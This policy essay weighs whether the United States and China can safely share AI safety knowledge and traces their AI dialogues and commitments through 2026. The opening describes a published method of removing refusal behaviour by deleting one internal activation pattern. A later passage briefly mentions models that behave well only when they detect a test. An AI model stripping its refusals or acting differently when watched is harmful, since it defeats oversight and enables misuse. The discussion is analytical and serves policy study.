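In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single pattern of internal activity largely controlled whether each of 13 open chat models refused a harmful request. When they removed the pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing. An army could use this method on a downloaded model that declined to help plan an attack. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool that seldom refused, but a PLA contractor could try to make one itself by removing the pattern from a copy of DeepSeek.

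Arditi and his colleagues published their method, so the PLA could already read it and an official exchange would have added little. Knowledge of a particular model is more sensitive. If American researchers told Chinese colleagues which internal patterns cause a military model to misclassify a school as a barracks, they would reveal a way to attack the model. Rivals could avoid this by working on models that neither military uses.

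### Alignment training

Alignment training is meant to make a model do what its operators intend. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and the main model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback grew partly out of safety research, but it also made models much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. If American researchers had kept the method secret, Chinese chatbots might have improved more slowly.

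A permissive action link (PAL) only stops a weapon from working without permission. Alignment training can stop a model from doing what its operators don't want, but it also helps the model do what they want. An American commander would be glad if a Chinese drone never fired without an order, but not if it carried out its orders more reliably. This makes alignment training the hardest of these fields to share safely.

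But Chinese developers already know a great deal about reinforcement learning. DeepSeek published its own method in 2024, and other developers have since adopted it. The danger therefore depends on how much a particular exchange would add to published work. Scientists could, for example, share evidence that a common method teaches models to behave well only when they detect a test. This would help the other side repair its models, but it would also make both countries less likely to deploy a system they wrongly thought was safe.

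### Model security

Model security is most like the PAL case, because general ideas are much safer to share than the details of a particular defence. American and Chinese experts could agree that developers should encrypt a model's weights, require two people to approve any copy, and record who had access, without having to name any company that had failed to do so. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint research on encryption and on ways for an outsider to check a developer's security without seeing the model.

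Better security would benefit both countries by making it harder for criminals to steal a model that could design cyberattacks. But it would also make it harder for the countries' intelligence agencies to steal or sabotage each other's models, which would weaken deterrence based on the threat of sabotage. It would do little for openly published models, which anyone can download.

### Whether safer technology encourages racing

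Even knowledge that gives neither side an advantage could be dangerous if it encouraged both to move faster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses a mathematical model to study when states deploy a technology before they know how to limit its risks. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Safety cooperation that also helped it catch up could therefore remove a reason for restraint. When the rivals are highly hostile, the model gives less reason to expect restraint.

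The racing objection is that a state may respond to a better safety method by racing faster, which cancels the reduction in risk. Suppose a state's risk of causing a disaster equals its speed divided by its safety. At speed 2 and safety 10, the risk is 20 per cent. If a new method doubles safety to 20, the risk falls to 10 per cent. But if the state then doubles its speed to 4, the risk returns to 20 per cent.

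The United States also has to consider disasters that begin in China. Suppose the two countries start with the same speed and safety, a disaster in either would harm both, and the risks are independent. The United States then discovers the method:

| Who uses the method | Speed of each country | American risk | Chinese risk | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 20% | 20% | 36% |
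| Only the United States | 2 | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| Both | 2 | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Both | 3 | 15% | 15% | 28% |
| Both | 4 | 20% | 20% | 36% |

In this invented example, sharing the method reduces the total risk from 28 to 19 per cent if neither country changes speed. If sharing makes both countries go 50 per cent faster, the benefit disappears, and if they speed up more than that, sharing is worse than secrecy. The objection therefore depends on how much the countries speed up. The objection also applies to research that a country keeps to itself, because the United States might use its own safer models more boldly.

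How much safety knowledge would speed up a state's AI development depends on what is limiting it. If China is already developing AI as fast as its supply of chips allows, safer methods will not make it much faster. If its leaders are holding back because they fear losing control, a method that removes that fear could speed them up a lot. The Pentagon may speed up less than a cautious government would, since Hegseth had already decided that imperfect alignment was a smaller risk than moving too slowly.

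Joint testing could also change the race by showing each side how advanced the other is. If they learn that one is far ahead, both may relax, because the side behind is unlikely to win and the leader has little to fear. If they learn they are almost level, each may cut safety work to get ahead.

A leader could instead share knowledge in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader gives it other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects nuclear sites. The pact sometimes holds without outside enforcement, because each side wants to keep what it gets from the other. If the rewards for winning are high, however, it works only when the gap between the rivals is within a certain range.

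India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, shows how such a bargain can go wrong. Canada had supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes in the 1950s, and the United States had supplied heavy water to run it. India used plutonium from that reactor in the explosion. The suppliers could stop helping, but India still had the reactor and what its scientists had learned. An American government that caught China breaking an AI bargain would be in much the same position.

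## What have the United States and China agreed, and has it held?

The United States could catch China breaking an AI agreement only if the two had agreed to something specific. Since 2023 they have announced an official dialogue on AI three times, made one joint statement about nuclear weapons and agreed to set up an incident channel. According to the US treasury secretary, they have also agreed to keep humans involved in major military action. Both governments published most of these commitments in nearly the same words, but only American officials have described the last one.

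### From Woodside to Lima

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. Neither government announced a pledge to keep AI out of drones and nuclear command, which newspapers had predicted.

Officials took six months to arrange the first session. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, and Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, confirmed the session in a five-point consensus in April 2024. According to a summary by VOV, Vietnam's state broadcaster, the consensus listed AI, drug control and climate change as subjects for cooperation.

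The session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. Beijing also sent officials from its science ministry and its main planning agency, according to the Chinese summary translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The Carnegie Endowment's account suggests a more purely diplomatic Chinese delegation.

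According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing treated the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised discussion of dangerous technology. Chinese officials also raised chip controls, and the meeting produced no agreement.

Wang met Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, in Beijing that August, and the Chinese statement afterwards pointed to a second round of intergovernmental talks on AI, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue on AI* noted. That round did not take place before Biden left office. The two governments supported each other's resolutions on AI at the UN General Assembly that year, but these dealt with civilian AI.

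The most definite result came on 16 November 2024 in Lima, when Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published this statement. The two leaders also said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. In 2026, before the new dialogue began, Asia Society still called the nuclear statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

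The Lima promise covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. Suppose an AI early-warning system reports 40 incoming missiles and recommends targets for retaliation, and a president has ten minutes to accept or reject the advice. If she gives the order, a human has made the decision and her government has kept the promise, even if the warning was false and she could not check it. The American nuclear policy of 2022 went further, requiring a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision.

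Neither country is known to have planned to let a machine decide on nuclear war, so the promise probably didn't require either to change its plans. It may still be useful, because an officer who objects to automating part of a launch system can cite his own leader's public words. Each government can also now ask the other how it keeps the promise, though Biden and Xi did not assign anyone to do so.

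### The lapse and the revival

The Geneva talks ended when the Biden administration left office. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how Washington had staffed them, and notes that the State Department envoy's position also ended with the change of president. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, Xi mentioned AI as one of several possible subjects for cooperation, but the two governments announced no talks on it.

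In April 2026 Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted access to it. Trump visited Beijing the following month. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, said the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He did not mention Mythos, so the order of events is the main evidence that it revived the talks. But both governments worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), and a model like Mythos raises that concern.

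CISS, the Tsinghua centre, divided the risks into misuse by people outside governments, malfunctions of advanced systems, and wider effects on society. It advised the two governments to start by preventing misuse, which it considered the most promising area for early cooperation. A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic". She suggested narrower work, such as technical exchanges on testing and joint or separate exercises to rehearse an AI crisis.

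American and Chinese officials had resumed talks on AI by 21 September, four days before Xi's visit to Washington ended. The talks took place during consultations on economic and trade issues, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

### Two texts from the September summit

The White House published its account of the summit on 25 September and the Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews quoted the passages on AI in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and they match closely:

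| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

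The difference over the name is mostly a matter of courtesy. China's Foreign Ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but continued to write "artificial intelligence". The two terms could cause trouble later, though, because researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly than the Trump administration does. A government that did not want to report an embarrassing accident could say the system involved was not a superintelligence.

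The agreement on substance matters more, because each government told its own public that it had accepted the same two tasks. But the tasks are small, and neither text defines what counts as an incident or limits what either country may build or use. Beijing had already announced the dialogue in May, so the channel was the only new commitment.

Trump and Xi described the point of the talks differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and said China did too, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi said that AI must always develop under human control. He also told Trump that the two countries could work together against its misuse, according to the Chinese summary reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). An incident channel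 suits both men because it lets Xi show concern about AI's dangers and doesn't require Trump to accept any regulation.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

It is unclear whether the round of talks due in November took place, as there was no public confirmation by the last week of the month that officials had met. On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times. A week later, EconoTimes described the talks as still due. On the day of the summit, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the two sides would work out the details of the channel in the coming days. Trump and Xi had discussed AI themselves, and either government could count that conversation as the promised exchange.

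Bessent announced the summit's main result on AI in a CNBC interview on 20 November, a day after the leaders met. The Straits Times, in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, quoted him describing it in more than one way. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" and that no "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

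These versions would restrict armies to very different degrees. A general might approve an offensive and send 500 drones that choose their own targets for a week. If the leaders agreed only that a human must launch a major operation, the general would have complied. If they agreed that major actions must not be autonomous, compliance would depend on whether one drone strike is "major" or the strikes count together. If they agreed that a human must be involved in every military decision, the general would have broken the agreement hundreds of times. Bessent did not say which version the leaders had accepted, or whether a person who only watches a screen is "involved".

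The Chinese government has not confirmed any of them in its published account. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which drew on Xinhua, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This fits what Bessent said, but Xi had used almost the same words in September, and they could apply to civilian uses such as chatbots as well as to weapons. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding on military decisions.

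Trump was vaguer than his treasury secretary. On 20 November he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*. He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reported that the White House did not respond when The Epoch Times asked for more information about the agreement.

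The missing text has two plausible explanations. Xi may have agreed in conversation to a principle that China already supports, and Bessent may have made it sound firmer for an American audience. Or the leaders may have reached a real understanding and left their officials to write it down. The two governments published a sentence of this kind after Lima, so they can do it when both want to. Until they do so again, the Shenzhen understanding is best treated as an American report of a private conversation.

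Bessent argued that the promise had "nothing to do with competition", so the United States could keep it and still compete to stay ahead in AI. His argument is doubtful for military AI, because armies want it partly for its speed, and waiting for a person slows it down. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council supported the leaders' idea but warned VOA that commanders under pressure would come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless there were clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans.

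Both countries could also keep the loosest version of the promise without changing anything. People still plan and order military campaigns, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already called for some human judgment. Ilaria Mazzocco of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told AP that governments have little incentive to restrict their own capabilities if they do not believe a competitor will do the same. A promise that requires no change avoids this problem but does little to make anyone safer.

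### The meeting with Putin and the plans for Miami

Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen on the same day and issued a declaration. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) lists its four points, none of which is about AI. The leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, called for reform of the United Nations, planned to produce more refined petroleum and criticised the International Criminal Court.

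The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) also doesn't list AI among the other subjects, which include Ukraine, the Middle East, Korea and the law of the sea. The leaders may have mentioned AI in private, but they made no public commitment on it. They repeated the Reagan-Gorbachev statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but missed an easy opportunity to add the Lima sentence, which would then have covered the three largest nuclear arsenals.

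The promised nuclear dialogue could still address this. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, Xi also proposed a system for the three powers to communicate in a crisis. They could use it to warn each other that an AI system had penetrated a nuclear command network, though none of the leaders is reported to have suggested this use.

Past talks give little reason to assume that the new ones will continue. American and Chinese officials last met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, the same month as the Woodside summit. The Arms Control Association reports that China then declined a follow-up meeting because the United States was sending arms to Taiwan.

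Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December at the G20 summit at Trump's Doral resort in Miami. They confirmed the meeting in September, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) still listed it after Shenzhen. Neither government has said publicly what the two leaders will do about AI there. The summit would be an obvious occasion to publish the understanding on military decisions or name the people who will run the incident channel.

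### Why the Treasury runs the talks

Bessent and the economic negotiators now handle the AI talks, which diplomats and national-security staff handled in 2024. Bessent has explained the dialogue's purpose, announced its planned work on testing and described the military understanding. The September talks took place within the trade consultations. Neither text the two governments published that month gives their defence ministries a role in the AI dialogue, though the governments agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

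The best argument for this arrangement is that the economic negotiators keep meeting. Tariffs and farm exports give both governments a steady reason to talk, while China has suspended military contacts and arms-control talks several times over Taiwan. Bessent also speaks for Trump more convincingly than an envoy several ranks below him could. The Treasury has its own reason to be involved, because it helps American banks prepare for cyberattacks. An AI agent that broke into a payment system could cause a financial crisis in both countries.

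Beijing may also find the arrangement easier. It treated the Geneva talks as part of the wider relationship, so it has little reason to object when Washington discusses AI alongside trade. Chinese officials can discuss an accident at an American AI company with a finance minister without first deciding whether to talk to the Pentagon.

The drawback is that trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions. If China offered to share information about dangerous models in return for more Nvidia chips, the same American team would have to judge both the safety benefit and what the United States would give up by allowing the sales. To avoid this, Brookings recommended keeping discussions of export controls and regulation separate from technical talks on AI risk. Under its plan, each side would share tools for a short list of well-defined dangers, and the governments would consider red lines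 or limits on releasing models only after building some trust.

A trade dispute could also interrupt the safety work. According to Mint, the two governments extended their trade truce by two months past its 10 November expiry, so it will run out around 10 January 2027 unless they renew it. An emergency channel should stay open even if tariff talks collapse, but neither government has said whether it would.

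The Treasury also lacks authority over much of what the United States has promised. Bessent cannot order Hegseth to keep a human involved in a military operation, and China's trade officials do not command the PLA. Even exchanging testing methods would require CAISI, the American testing centre, which is part of the Commerce Department. Bessent had recently disagreed with that department's head, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, although he played down the disagreement in his CNBC interview.

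The Treasury could reasonably start the process because it can get senior Chinese officials to negotiate. It would then hand each task to the people able to do it. Civilian testers would exchange methods, a permanent office would answer the incident line, and military officers would define human involvement in military action. Godek and Elmgren proposed civilian and military subgroups for much the same reason. If the work stays with a few senior negotiators, it could end when they leave office, as the Geneva talks did.

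### What happened after the 2015 cyber agreement

An earlier agreement between the two countries, on hacking, is an example of how a promise about computers can turn out. For years, American companies had complained that Chinese military hackers were stealing their designs and business plans. The US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with such theft in May 2014, and in August 2015 the press reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions. Shortly before visiting Washington that September, Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate.

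Obama and Xi announced the agreement on 25 September 2015. Under it, neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Each would respond promptly when the other asked for help in investigating a cyberattack. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how well they were handling these requests, and officials would set up a hotline for requests that stalled. The ministers met in December 2015 and twice in 2016.

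The agreement did not ban spying. Hackers thought to be Chinese had recently taken the records of about 22 million people from the US government's personnel office. The new rule would have allowed this, because a government can use such records to identify spies without giving any company an advantage. Whether a theft broke the rule depended on what the thief meant to do with the information. That was hard to prove for information about something like a jet engine, which interests both an air force and a manufacturer.

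Private security companies could measure some of the hacking that followed, because hackers leave traces in their victims' networks. In June 2016 the American company FireEye published a study of 262 intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that it believed were based in China. The number of intrusions had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. But another company, CrowdStrike, had reported attempts to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the weeks after the agreement, the first a day later.

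The hacking later increased again. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The following month the Justice Department charged two men, whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with a hacking campaign that had reached companies in at least a dozen countries. China denied the accusations, which came during a trade war between the two governments.

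Some analysts credit the fall to American pressure, because Beijing negotiated when sanctions looked likely. But FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The indictments could explain that timing, but so could Xi's domestic policy. He was fighting corruption in the PLA and bringing its hackers under central control, which would have stopped officers from stealing secrets for companies on the side. Others suspect that much of the hacking moved to the Ministry of State Security, whose staff were better at hiding. If so, outsiders missed some of the later intrusions, and the real fall was smaller than it appeared.

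These explanations can all be partly true. The agreement probably helped reduce commercial theft for a year or two, because Xi already wanted more control over his hackers and Obama had a penalty ready. It did not hold once relations worsened and the most capable hackers worked for an agency that was harder to catch. It was still worth having if it spared American companies some losses in the meantime.

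### What each AI commitment requires

The agreement of 2015 banned a particular kind of act and gave named ministers a schedule for checking on it. Victims could also see some of the violations. The AI commitments are weaker on nearly all of these points:

| Commitment | What the governments have defined | Who carries it out | Whether anyone can observe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold talks on AI (2023, renewed in May and September 2026) | The general subject and a date for one exchange | Diplomats and security staff in 2024, Treasury and trade officials in 2026 | Yes, if the governments announce the meetings |
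| Keep human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | The decision, but not what counts as control | The leaders and their nuclear commands | No, short of access to the most secret military systems |
| Develop military AI prudently (2024) | Nothing | Nobody named | No |
| Set up an incident channel (September 2026) | Its purpose, but not which incidents it covers | Nobody named publicly | Partly, because a victim may later learn of an incident that the other side kept quiet |
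| Exchange methods for testing models (expected, according to Bessent) | The general subject | Nobody named publicly | Partly, because each side sees what it receives but not what the other withholds |
| Keep humans involved in major military action (November 2026, according to Bessent) | Neither "involved" nor "major" | Nobody named | Hardly at all |

No breach of the Lima statement is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that it has held. If China or the United States gave a machine the power to launch nuclear weapons, it would have strong reason to hide this from the other. It might want to reveal the system to deter an attack, but the Soviet Union, which had a semi-automatic system for ordering retaliation after its leaders had died, kept that system secret throughout the Cold War.

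The promise to hold talks has the clearest record, and it is mixed. The governments kept it once in 2024, then let it lapse for more than a year without any obvious penalty to either. They revived it in 2026, when AI had become more dangerous and Trump and Xi were already meeting to settle other disputes, so the talks have depended more on those conditions than on anything the governments signed.

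The incident channel may last longer than the other commitments, even though the governments have defined so little of it. In 2015 China had to give up valuable stolen information, and its agencies were tempted to start again. A government that warns its rival about an escaped AI agent gives up much less, and may avoid being blamed for an attack. It would still be tempted to hide an accident that nobody had traced to it, or one that exposed a secret military project. The first few warnings about minor incidents would therefore be better evidence of whether the channel will last than another statement by the leaders.

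An army might gain a good deal by ignoring the understanding on military action during a war, and its enemy would probably not be able to tell. The two governments could make the understanding somewhat firmer by publishing a shared text, with examples that show whether a human must approve each target or only the operation as a whole. Officers on each side would then at least know what their own leaders had promised, and could train to the same rule in peacetime.
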